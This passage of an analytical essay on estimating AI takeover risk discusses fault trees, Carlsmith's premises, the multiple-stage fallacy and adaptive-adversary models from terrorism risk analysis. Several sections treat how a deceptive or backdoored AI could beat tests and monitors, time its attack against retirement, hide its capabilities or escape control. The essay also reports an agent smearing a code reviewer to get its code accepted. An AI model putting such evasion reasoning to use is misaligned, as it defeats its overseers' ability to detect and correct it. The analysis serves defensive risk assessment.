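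There is some experimental evidence that safety training methods can fail together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) on a model with a backdoor, which made it misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared in its input. The backdoor survived training on human feedback, on examples of good behaviour, and on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Multiplying the failure rates of the three methods would have greatly underestimated the chance that all of them would fail.

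The comparison is theoretical and doesn't provide a value for β, because a shared failure mode may rarely occur, or may be nearly certain to defeat one technique and only slightly likely to defeat the other. It also covers only training and design methods, leaving out monitoring and outside evaluation. Dung and Mai consider these methods promising additions because they work so differently. They suggest that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the rest.

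### Carlsmith's six premises

The probabilities of steps that aren't independent can still be multiplied if each one is conditional on all the steps before it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) multiplies six probabilities this way, for premises about AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand how power works in the world.

| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
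|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
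| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith asked readers to treat these numbers as very tentative. By May 2022, about a year after first publishing the report, he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. Sampling those probabilities from distributions narrowed the range, but he noted that this method missed some kinds of correlation. The same effect makes the interval in the June bow-tie so narrow.

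The bow-tie analysis compares its result with expert estimates, including Carlsmith's, and takes the agreement as support. But it also uses his numbers as inputs. For example, it supports its failure rate for scalable alignment with his 40 percent for the third premise, although he was estimating how hard a problem is, not how likely a safeguard is to fail. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent.

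### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objects to this style of estimate and calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a very small number.

The standard example, which the Alignment Forum's entry *multiple stage fallacy* recounts, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each, and so about a 2 percent chance overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while the probability on prediction markets was 75 percent.

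The low forecast in August may have been reasonable, but the estimates for the later stages were probably mistaken. If Trump has already won four times, the forecaster has misjudged his appeal, so Trump's chances at the fifth stage should be much higher than they looked at the start. *The multiple stage fallacy*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces a passage in which Yudkowsky puts this problem first. People who know they have to multiply conditional probabilities still tend to update too little when they only imagine the earlier stages happening.

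The correct rule for three events is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is true whether or not the events are independent. To see how much the conditions can matter, suppose AI is equally likely to turn out hard or easy to control. Each of three bad steps has a 90 percent chance of occurring if it is hard and a 10 percent chance if it is easy. Before anything happens, each step has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent.

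If the first step occurs, control is probably hard, so the chance of the second rises to 82 percent. If the second also occurs, the chance of the third is 89 percent. The correct product is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36.5 percent, nearly three times the result of multiplying the unconditional probabilities.

Carlsmith's probabilities are already conditional on the earlier premises, so this part of the objection applies only if he updated too little on those premises, which he concedes he might have. If he had put premises 4 and 5 at 80 and 60 percent, on the grounds that a world where the first three hold is already dangerous, the total would rise from 5.1 to about 9.5 percent.

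Even with correct conditioning, two other problems remain. The first is that people avoid extreme probabilities. If someone never gives a stage more than 80 percent, the product is at most 51 percent for three stages, 26 percent for six and 7 percent for twelve, even if every stage is almost certain. Carlsmith checked for this by restating his argument with three premises, which also came to about 5 percent, but this is a weak test because he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent.

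Multiplying the conditional probabilities of the premises gives the probability that all of them are true, but a catastrophe could happen even if some are false. Carlsmith therefore treats his 5 percent as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit his premises. He also writes that he would feel much less worried if he learned that one of the premises was false. If he is right, the missing routes matter less than errors in the conditional probabilities.

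Yudkowsky goes too far in calling the method "doomed". Silver's forecast is memorable because the unlikely event happened, and one failure doesn't show how often stage-by-stage forecasts go wrong. Carlsmith also points out that using fewer premises can hide how many things must happen, and that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better.

### Is ruin disjunctive?

Some people who expect a catastrophe reverse the argument. They say ruin is disjunctive, because survival requires many things to go right and any single failure is enough for disaster. In fault tree terms, they put the threats under an OR gate. The choice of gate can affect the answer more than any of the probabilities, as with the undecided gates in ASI-PATH.

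This version can be abused too. The Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns that a long list of alternative routes can make an event look too likely, just as a long list of required stages can make it look too unlikely. Positive dependence between steps, which raises the overall probability under an AND gate, lowers it under an OR gate. In the example with hard and easy control, if any one of the three steps were enough for disaster, treating them as independent would give 87.5 percent. The correct figure is 63.5 percent, because the steps tend to occur in the same world.

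| Three steps with a 50% chance each | If independent | If they share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| All three are necessary | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| Any one is enough | 87.5% | 63.5% |

Ignoring a shared cause therefore exaggerates both the optimist's case and the pessimist's. Which gate is right depends on the events. A takeover needs a capable AI and an AI with harmful goals, so those two belong under an AND gate, as they do in ASI-PATH. Each may come about in many alternative ways.

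### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers, start from survival in their paper *AI Survival Stories*. Their argument for doom has two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. By "destroy" they mean extinction, near-extinction, or humans losing the ability to make meaningful choices. Humanity survives if one of four stories comes true:

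- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming that powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable AI systems that would.

Cappelen and colleagues compare four stories of how humanity could survive to four biased coins. Humanity tosses them in order and survives as soon as one lands heads. The probability of each story is conditional on the earlier ones having failed, so the probability of doom is the product of the four failure probabilities. They calculate this product for several imaginary people.

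| Who is estimating | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.3% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist thinks each story nine times as likely as the pessimist does, but their estimates of doom differ by a factor of more than 6,000. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable, because every story faces serious difficulties. A low estimate of doom requires great confidence in some of the stories. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 50 percent can put the chance of doom below 5 percent only if they are more than 90 percent sure that alignment or oversight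 will work.

The multiple-stage problem applies to lists of survival stories too. Adding a fifth story at 50 percent would cut the moderate optimist's estimate of doom from 6.3 to 3.1 percent, and an optimist could add more stories. The last two stories also share weaknesses. Both rely on fallible people and equipment, and an AI in conflict with humanity would be harder to align and to oversee. If alignment has failed, oversight may therefore be less likely to succeed than it seemed beforehand. Lowering the alignment fan's figure for oversight from 40 to 20 percent raises their estimate of doom from 21.6 to 28.8 percent.

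The figure for oversight also has to cover the thousands of years that Cappelen and colleagues want humanity to survive. If the years are independent, a yearly risk of 0.1 percent gives a 63 percent chance of disaster over 1,000 years.

In a published reply, Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics questions whether one successful story is enough, because some risks accumulate. As AI spreads through the economy, government and the military, these systems may become more fragile and dependent on one another, until a shock brings them down together. She compares this to a financial crisis, which can happen without any single powerful bank planning it. A technical plateau wouldn't remove this danger, because AI that already existed could cause it.

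If she is right, the model counts some disasters as survival. Suppose that 10 percent of the worlds in which one of the four stories comes true still end in an accumulated catastrophe. The moderate optimist's estimate would then rise from 6.3 to about 16 percent. Nobody could find this error by changing the four original probabilities, because it is in the model's structure.

### Bayesian networks and what they cost

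A Bayesian network is a diagram that represents dependence directly. Each variable has arrows from the variables that influence it and a table of its probabilities for every combination of their values. Jackson and colleagues see two main advantages in using these networks for AI risk: the networks show which steps depend on which, and analysts can update them when new evidence arrives.

Suppose a dangerous AI has a 10 percent chance of being deceptive, and three tests are meant to catch it. Each test misses the AI 90 percent of the time if it is deceptive and 10 percent of the time if it is not. In the network, a "deceptive" node has an arrow to each test.

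Each test on its own misses the AI 18 percent of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 0.6 percent chance that all three miss it. The network gives 0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.1³, or about 7.4 percent, which is more than twelve times as high.

In this network, halving the rate at which the tests miss a non-deceptive AI leaves the total at about 7.3 percent, while halving the chance that the AI is deceptive lowers it to about 3.7 percent. If auditors later discover that one test missed the AI, the chance that it is deceptive rises from 10 to 50 percent, so they should trust the other two tests much less.

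Finding numbers for the correlations is difficult. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has 10 pairs that might be correlated, while a model with ten has 45. The 23 inputs on the left side of the June bow-tie form 253 pairs. Most current models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection.

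A network reduces this burden by leaving out most of the arrows, but every missing arrow is another assumption. The tables can also become very large. A yes-or-no variable that depends on three others needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of these from judgement. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling the dependencies can add parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of doing so. An ordinary network can't contain loops, so it would be hard to apply to AI systems that help to build their own successors.

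For most analyses of AI takeover, a small network with a few well-chosen common causes is therefore probably better than a complete one. The June bow-tie lists scalable alignment three times, limits on computing power three times, and both interpretability and international governance twice, so only 11 of its 17 barriers are distinct. Giving each distinct barrier a single node, and adding one for a deceptive AI, would capture some of the most obvious dependencies without requiring estimates of 253 correlations.

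## What changes when the attacker responds to the defences?

A Bayesian network can show which safeguards are likely to fail together, but its probabilities usually stay fixed. If a defender blocks one route, the model lowers the risk on that route and leaves the others unchanged. An adaptive adversary, one that observes the defences and responds to them, would switch to another route. Specialists in terrorism risk were arguing about this problem, mostly because of one event tree, well before anyone drew a fault tree of an AI takeover.

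### The bioterrorism event tree

A 2004 presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess the threat of biological weapons every two years. The department's 2006 assessment ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would release them. Its event tree began with how often a group starts an attack, then covered the choice of target and agent, and ended with possible further attacks. Experts assigned probabilities to the terrorists' decisions just as they did to chance events.

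A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed this work in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). It found mathematical errors and needless complexity, and advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it. Its most basic objection was that the tree treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like storms. The committee wanted the probability of each decision to be "an output of analysis, not an input".

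*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a later chapter of the same report, points out that the probabilities experts assigned to terrorists' decisions did not depend on how much damage an attack would do. In an event tree built this way, stockpiling a vaccine against one agent reduces the damage from that agent without making terrorists any more likely to choose another. The committee asked the department to explore models of intelligent adversaries as a supplement to event trees rather than as a replacement.

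DHS contested the findings. The attachments to its response include a poll of risk and decision analysts by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who later wrote a journal article defending the use of probabilities.

### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

Much of the dispute concerned a simpler formula that the department also used:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticises a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs (vulnerability) and the damage from a successful attack (consequence). Cox objected that the formula leaves out correlations between the three, and argued that it can't be used to work out how best to divide a budget among defences.

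To see why correlations matter, suppose a warehouse is well guarded half the time and badly guarded the other half. An attack would succeed 10 percent of the time when the guard is good and 90 percent when it is bad, so the average vulnerability is 50 percent. If the overall chance of an attack is 10 percent, the formula gives a 5 percent chance of a successful one. But if the attackers come only when the guard is bad, the true chance is 9 percent. A second warehouse with the same chance of being attacked and a constant vulnerability of 70 percent has a risk of 7 percent. The formula therefore wrongly ranks the second warehouse as riskier than the first.

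Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the use of such probabilities in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They accepted that terrorists are intelligent and may adapt, and suggested game theory as one of several further tools. But they considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of risk. They also held that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether the risk comes from terrorism, natural hazards or engineered systems.

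### Estimates that the attacker can read

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, disputed this last claim with several invented examples. In one, the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has read the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too difficult. The attacker therefore chooses the third, so any ranking the experts produce is wrong once the attacker acts on it.

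In another example, the attacker doesn't know which attack would work and copies the defender's top choice. The attacker then tries whichever attack the defender ranked first, so a random ranking would be as accurate as the experts' ranking.

The defender can also make a mistake when the analysis is secret, because the attacker may learn something the defender doesn't know. Suppose an attacker must choose between plan A, with a 30 percent chance of working, and plan B, with a 60 percent chance. Without a defence, a successful attack kills one million people. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both, but can't change either plan's chance of working.

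If the attacker can't investigate further, they choose B, and the defender should concentrate on B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, they will switch to A 40 percent of the time. Brown and Cox calculate that defending only against B would then save 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence would save 576,000. The table extends their example to all three cases they describe.

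| What the attacker can find out first | Chance of an attack | Chance of a successful attack | Expected deaths, defending only against B | Expected deaths, splitting the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 100% | 60% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 100% | 72% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 72% | 72% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation for a defender who doesn't know which case applies. This means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad, which here is splitting the defence. They also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both plans, because the attacker sometimes learns that neither would work and gives up. The number of attacks is lowest in that case, but successful attacks and expected deaths are lowest when the attacker can find out nothing more.

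In their last example, the defender has historical data on two types of attack but doesn't know which ones elite attackers carried out.

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

In the bottom row, type A looks about four times as likely to succeed as type B, so the defender strengthens the defences against type A. The attackers then move to type B, where both groups succeed about twice as often as they did with type A. Type A had looked more dangerous only because elite attackers usually chose it. A developer who pooled test results from strong and weak AI models could make the same mistake.

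Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that Brown and Cox had offered toy examples without proof that their methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

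Brown and Cox are right about the general claim. But a counterexample doesn't show how wrong a typical estimate is, and Ezell was right to ask for evidence that the alternatives do better. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Brown and Cox accept that an analyst can model what an attacker might learn, for instance with a decision tree, and derive probabilities from the model. They object to asking experts for the probabilities directly and keeping them when the defences change.

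### Two routes and two defences

A small example shows how much the attacker's response can matter. An attacker can reach a goal by route 1, which succeeds 30 percent of the time, or route 2, which succeeds 25 percent. The defender can use only one of two defences. A concentrated defence cuts route 1's success rate to 5 percent and leaves route 2's at 25 percent, while a spread defence cuts both to 20 percent.

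| How the attacker chooses | No defence | Concentrated defence | Spread defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each route half the time, whatever the defences | 27.5% | 15% | 20% |
| The best route open | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Always route 1, unaware of any defence | 30% | 5% | 20% |

If the attacker takes the best route open, the concentrated defence reduces the risk only from 30 to 25 percent. Blocking route 1 completely wouldn't reduce it further, because the attacker has already switched to the other route. An analyst who assumes that the attacker chooses each route half the time would expect the risk to fall from 27.5 to 15 percent.

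The attacker's response also changes which defence is better. The concentrated defence wins by 15 to 20 percent when the attacker's choices are fixed, but the spread defence wins by 20 to 25 percent when the attacker switches.

In the third row, the risk falls to 5 percent because the attacker doesn't know about the defence and attacks where it is concentrated. This is a reason to keep some defences secret, although the benefit may not last, since a failed attempt could reveal the defence.

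### Turning chance into choice

The simplest fix is to turn the event tree into a decision tree by removing the probabilities from the points where the attacker makes a decision. The analyst works backwards from the end of the tree, calculating the expected result of each option and assuming that the attacker picks the one they like best. Events that nobody chooses, such as equipment failures, keep their probabilities.

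The National Academies committee described how the department could convert its tree. The department would turn terrorists' decisions into choices that maximise expected damage, remove the stages for attack frequency and repeated attacks, use a simpler model of the consequences, and ask experts for single probabilities instead of distributions over probabilities. The new tree would describe the attack from the terrorists' point of view, so the defender's actions would appear as uncertain events.

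Gregory Parnell, who had chaired the committee, developed this approach further with Smith and Moxley in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (2010). In their model, the defender invests, the attacker chooses an attack, and the defender responds to it. Between these decisions are uncertainties about whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does. The analyst can compare the risk with and without each investment, letting the attacker choose again each time. Parnell and colleagues demonstrated the calculation with notional data, so their results don't estimate how likely bioterrorism is.

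### Attack–defence trees

An attack–defence tree is an attack tree that also contains the defender's measures. The analyst places each countermeasure under the attack step it hinders, then places the attacker's ways around that countermeasure under it, and so on.

Suppose a thief trying to get into someone's e-mail account has a 40 percent chance of obtaining the password and a 15 percent chance of persuading the provider to reset it. The owner then starts requiring a code sent by phone for logins with the existing password. The thief has a 10 percent chance of getting around this by stealing the phone. If the two thefts are independent, the password route now has a 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 percent, chance of success. But the thief can switch to the provider, so the account's overall risk falls from 40 to 15 percent, not to 4 percent.

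An attack–defence tree makes it easy to calculate how an attacker would switch routes, as long as the analyst works out the best route again after adding each defence. It also shows which defences themselves need protection. But a basic tree doesn't show what the attacker knows, so an analyst who takes the best route after every change is assuming that the attacker has noticed the change and judged it correctly.

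### Leader-follower games

In a leader-follower game, the defender acts first and the attacker sees the defence before choosing an attack. The defender therefore has to work out the attacker's best response to every possible defence and choose the defence where that response does the least harm. Cox recommended such models as an alternative to the product formula.

The committee's version has a third stage, in which the defender limits the damage. If d is a defence, a is an attack and m is a way of limiting the damage, the defender solves:

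min over d, max over a, min over m, of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)]

The defender can use a vaccine in the third stage only if they bought it in the first. In the two-route example, which has no third stage, the spread defence is better by this calculation because the attacker's best response to it succeeds 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent against the concentrated defence.

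The model assumes the attacker wants exactly what the defender wants to avoid. Even if the attacker has some other aim or makes mistakes, the damage will be no greater than the calculated maximum. But this holds only for attacks the analyst has listed, and only if the damage estimates are right. A defender who always prepares for the worst attack may also spend too little on a more likely one.

An attacker can succeed much more often when the defender is predictable. Suppose the defender can guard only one route at a time, and that guarding a route cuts its success rate to 5 percent. If the attacker can see which route is guarded, the defender's best option is to guard route 1 and accept a 25 percent risk on route 2. If the attacker can't see which one is guarded, the defender can choose at random, guarding route 1 five-ninths of the time. Both routes then have a success rate of about 16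 percent, so even an attacker who knows these odds can't do better by choosing one over the other.

This is an equilibrium, meaning neither side can improve its expected result by changing only its own strategy. The National Academies committee used the same reasoning in an appendix comparing defences against smallpox. For anyone supervising an AI, this reasoning supports unannounced checks at irregular times.

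### Adversarial risk analysis

Standard game theory often assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and options, knows that the other knows its own, and so on indefinitely. This is a strong assumption about a terrorist group and perhaps a stronger one about an AI. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* explains that adversarial risk analysis combines game theory with risk analysis and does not assume common knowledge.

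The analyst takes the defender's point of view and treats the attacker's aims and beliefs as uncertain. They assign probabilities to different kinds of attacker, work out what each kind would do, and combine the results. The analysis then produces the probability of each attack, as the committee wanted, but it still depends on the analyst's judgements about the attacker.

Suppose a defender thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the attacker knows the defences and picks the better of the two routes, a 30 percent chance that they always use route 1 because they are unaware of any defence, and a 20 percent chance that they pick at random. With the concentrated defence, the risk is 0.5 × 25 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 15, or 17 percent. With the spread defence, it is 20 percent whatever the attacker does. The concentrated defence is therefore better on these assumptions, although the spread defence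 was better in the leader-follower game.

*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) applies event trees, Bayesian networks, decision trees, games and adversarial risk analysis to the same illustrative problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. Merrick and Parnell found it hard to judge directly what an attacker would do, particularly when the attacker adapts. Adversarial risk analysis breaks this judgement into smaller ones and shows how the risk changes when the defences change. *Defender‐Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism* (2016) assumes a rational defender but doesn't require attackers to maximise their expected utility.

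| Method | What the analyst must know about the attacker's aims | About the attacker's knowledge | About the attacker's options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probability tree | Nothing explicit; the probabilities have to reflect them | Nothing explicit; the same applies | The routes, with a probability for each |
| Decision tree | What the attacker tries to maximise | What the attacker knows at each decision | The choices at each decision |
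| Attack–defence tree | The goal, and whether the attacker prefers the cheapest, easiest or likeliest route | Usually treated as complete | Attacks, countermeasures and ways around them |
| Leader-follower game | One objective, often the opposite of the defender's | The attacker sees the defence before choosing | Every attack, with its damage under each defence |
| Adversarial risk analysis | A range of possible aims, with probabilities | A range of possible beliefs, with probabilities | The options each kind of attacker may have |

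The methods lower in the table make it easier for others to see and question the analyst's assumptions, but they don't remove the uncertainty about the attacker. All of them need a list of options, and red teaming, in which people play the attacker, could find some of the missing ones. The committee recommended red teaming as fairly cheap, but warned that it doesn't show how to divide money among defences.

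### Is a misaligned AI an adaptive adversary?

Terrorists clearly have aims and watch their opponents. A misaligned AI may or may not do the same. It would be an adaptive adversary to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- It pursues much the same outcome from one attempt to the next.
- It can learn about the defences, by reading about them or by running into them.
- It has more than one route within its abilities.
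- It can change routes before the defenders change the defences.

An AI that lacks any one of these won't reliably move to another route when defenders block the first.

A capable agent could meet all four. Its training data may include published safety analyses, or it may find them with a search tool. It could then avoid whatever the analysts rank as most dangerous, as in Brown and Cox's first example. Developers have an advantage over counterterrorism agencies because they can control much of what the AI reads. They could publish their methods so that outsiders can find mistakes, but withhold the details of particular checks.

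If a deceptive AI behaves well only in tests, an analyst who puts its measured failure rate into a fault tree will underestimate the risk. Running more of the same tests would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would still be too low.

The AI may also wait. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who acts only when the chance of success reaches some threshold. Suppose an AI gets one opportunity a day, and its chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Without other limits, a patient AI would nearly always succeed in the end. But developers replace their models, so suppose that after each day of waiting there is a 5 percent chance that they retire this one. If the AI's threshold is p, its overall chance of success is:

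[(1 − p) / (1 − 0.95p)] × [(1 + p) / 2]

The first factor is the chance that the AI acts before its developers retire it, and the second is its average chance of success when it acts.

| Lowest chance at which the AI acts | Average wait without retirement | Success rate when it acts | Overall success with 5% daily retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 day | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 2 days | 75% | 71% |
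| 90% | 10 days | 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 100 days | 99.5% | 17% |

The AI's success rate depends heavily on its patience, which a tree with one fixed probability leaves out. Retiring models sooner may also be a defence. In the table, raising the daily chance of retirement from 5 to 20 percent lowers the highest success rate the AI can reach with any threshold from about 76 percent to 62.5 percent. This works only if the next model doesn't share the harmful goal, since otherwise the AI could leave the attempt to its successor.

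### The case for treating it as a faulty machine

Other AI systems may not be strategic at all. A language model's behaviour can change with the wording of a request, and two copies given different instructions may work towards different goals. Many systems keep no memory between conversations, so a copy that meets a barrier in one conversation may have no record of it in the next. A model's information about the defences may also be out of date or wrong unless someone gives it newer information.

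Such a system could still do serious harm, but its failures would resemble those of a faulty component. If it deletes the wrong files in one in every 1,000 tasks, and the tests resemble its real work, that rate is a reasonable estimate for the next 1,000 tasks. Blocking one kind of error would not make it seek out another. Assuming it always finds the best route would exaggerate the risk and might lead developers to spend money on the wrong defence.

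Some cases are intermediate. An agent whose only goal is to finish its task may try another way in when a system denies it access. It switches routes as an adaptive adversary would during that task, but has no plan beyond it.

Training can have a similar effect even if the AI plans nothing. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of tasks, and a monitor can detect it in 8 percent but not in the other 2 percent. Developers train the model against what the monitor catches until the detectable part falls to 1 percent. The measured rate has fallen from 8 to 1 percent, but the true rate has fallen only from 10 to 3 percent. The monitor now misses two-thirds of the remaining misbehaviour, so its old detection rate of 80 percent no longer applies.

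The answer for one model may not hold for the next. Jackson and colleagues note that existing cybersecurity frameworks can't represent how a weakness becomes easier to exploit as AI capabilities grow rapidly. A new version may be able to use attack routes that the old one couldn't, or keep track of its aims for longer.

### When is a fixed-probability tree acceptable?

A fixed probability is most defensible for events that the AI doesn't choose, such as a power cut or a tired reviewer missing a warning, provided that the AI can't cause them or wait for them. For the AI's own behaviour, the analyst needs to assume that:

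- the AI behaves the same way in the tests that supplied the numbers as it does in real use
- it doesn't choose its moment according to its chance of success
- a new defence, or a published estimate, doesn't change which route it takes
- the model, its tools and its access stay roughly the same for as long as anyone uses the estimate.

The third assumption matters less if the AI has only one workable route, or if the analyst re-estimates the probabilities for each defence. An analyst who can't justify these assumptions can still use the tree to find an upper limit, by assuming the AI takes its best route at every choice. That limit covers only the routes in the tree, and the AI's goal may be unknown.

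An analyst can check whether assuming a strategic AI affects the decision by running the tree twice, once with the AI's choices fixed and once with the AI taking the best route open to it. If both runs favour the same defence, the analyst can choose it without settling whether the AI is strategic.

In the example with two routes, the better defence differs between the runs. Suppose the AI switches to the best route with probability w and otherwise picks a route at random. The risk is then 15 + 10w percent with the concentrated defence and 20 percent with the spread one. The spread defence is better if w is above one half, so the analyst only needs to judge whether the AI is more likely than not to switch.

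## What if the AI's goal and its routes cannot be listed in advance?

An analyst who assumes that the AI takes its best route needs to know what the AI is trying to reach and which routes lead there. Three separate problems can get in the way:

- Unknown goal: nobody knows what the AI is trying to achieve, so the analyst doesn't know what to write at the root of the tree.
- Incomplete list of routes: the analyst knows which outcome to prevent but misses some of the ways to reach it.
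- Harm without an attack: the AI isn't working against anyone, but people lose control of it all the same.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy its supplies. The agent may have a goal that nobody has thought of. It may want a larger budget, as the analyst expected, but get it by flattering a manager, which the analyst didn't expect. Or it may do its job so well that the staff stop checking its orders and eventually forget how to buy anything without it. Adding routes to an attack tree does little good if the goal at its root is wrong, and neither adding routes nor correcting the goal helps much in the third case, where there is no attacker.

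### Frameworks designed for human attackers

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examined whether methods for tracking human attackers could also detect an AI outside human control. They published the study in June through Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, after twelve weeks of part-time work. It draws on 14 anonymous interviews with people in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity operations and human rights investigations.

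They compared three frameworks from threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods. They judged the Cyber Kill Chain the least transferable to AI, because it assumes a sequence of stages that an AI may not follow.

Bollinger and colleagues based their analysis on the Diamond Model, which describes an intrusion by four features: the adversary, its capabilities, the infrastructure it uses and the victim. An analyst who finds a server sending out malicious e-mails can fill in the infrastructure and some of the capabilities, and leave the adversary blank for now. They chose the model partly because it allows such gaps and focuses on what people can observe. They consider infrastructure and capability the most useful features for AI, since it probably leaves more traces in computer systems than in social contacts.

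One proposal is to keep the structure of MITRE ATT&CK but change its content, because its techniques come from human intrusions. The 2026 threat matrix for AI agents already borrows the layout this way. One added tactic would be "capability concealment", in which an AI gives its supervisors plausible explanations while hiding how much it is doing.

Their table of eight kinds of suspicious AI behaviour shows the same preference. They match the Diamond Model and ATT&CK to five kinds each and the kill chain to only one, noting that it has limited applicability.

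The case against the kill chain is fairly weak, however. It rests on its proponents' own judgement and on one interviewee, who doubted the chain's sequential logic and said that AI behaviour may be too "scattered" to resemble a campaign. The objection also confuses the order in which an AI tries things with the order in which steps depend on each other. An AI may try things in an order no human would choose, but it still can't run a copy of itself before it has a computer to run it on. A kill chain may therefore predict an AI's next step poorly and still show correctly which steps depend on others.

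### Where the comparison with human attackers fails

The study sorts its wider objections into conceptual, operational and epistemological ones.

The conceptual objection concerns goals. Analysts usually infer human attackers' goals from their financial, ideological or political motives. One interviewee pointed out that even for an unfamiliar Russian-backed group, analysts have decades of research on what such groups want, but they have none for a rogue AI. The interviewee compared facing a rogue AI to facing an alien invasion.

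Bollinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent instructed to get its code accepted. When a reviewer rejected the code, the agent tried to damage the reviewer's reputation. People knew the agent's goal because someone had given it one, but they hadn't foreseen the route. The example is therefore better evidence that lists of routes are incomplete than that goals cannot be known.

The operational objection is that an AI could finish an attack before human analysts have collected the traces, and that the attack could be hard to attribute. Interviewees mentioned an agent that was active on a code repository for 56 hours without a break, which showed that it wasn't a person. A later agent could avoid this by being active only during normal working hours. Analysts who notice something odd also have to work out what it is before they can ask who is responsible. It could be a misaligned AI,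 an AI that a person has hijacked, normal behaviour in unusual conditions, or a company's attempt to make its product look impressive. Each would need a different tree with different barriers.

The epistemological objection is that people interpret behaviour in terms of human reasons, while even developers can't fully explain how their systems reach decisions. Analysts may mistake harmless optimisation for malice, or overlook real harm because it doesn't resemble anything they have seen before. The study therefore recommends focusing on an AI's observable behaviour. This helps, but defenders then need a list of warning signs instead of a list of goals, and that list can be incomplete too. Another interviewee warned that an AI's aims might be so strange that defenders wouldn't look for their effects.

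How much this matters depends on the kind of AI. The study considers two threat models, and the Diamond Model has different problems with each.

| | Power-seeking agent | Institutional compromise |
|---|---|---|
| How the AI gets access | It escapes its developer's control and acquires resources | An institution gives it access to important systems |
| What it pursues | Some goal, with self-preservation as a means to it | The target its operators set, such as efficiency |
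| What outsiders might notice | Unusual network traffic or cloud bills | Shifts in purchasing and budget records |
| Where the Diamond Model breaks down | No associates to trace, unclear motives, and an attack that may take only hours | No intrusion, no clear incident, and a victim that is also the operator |

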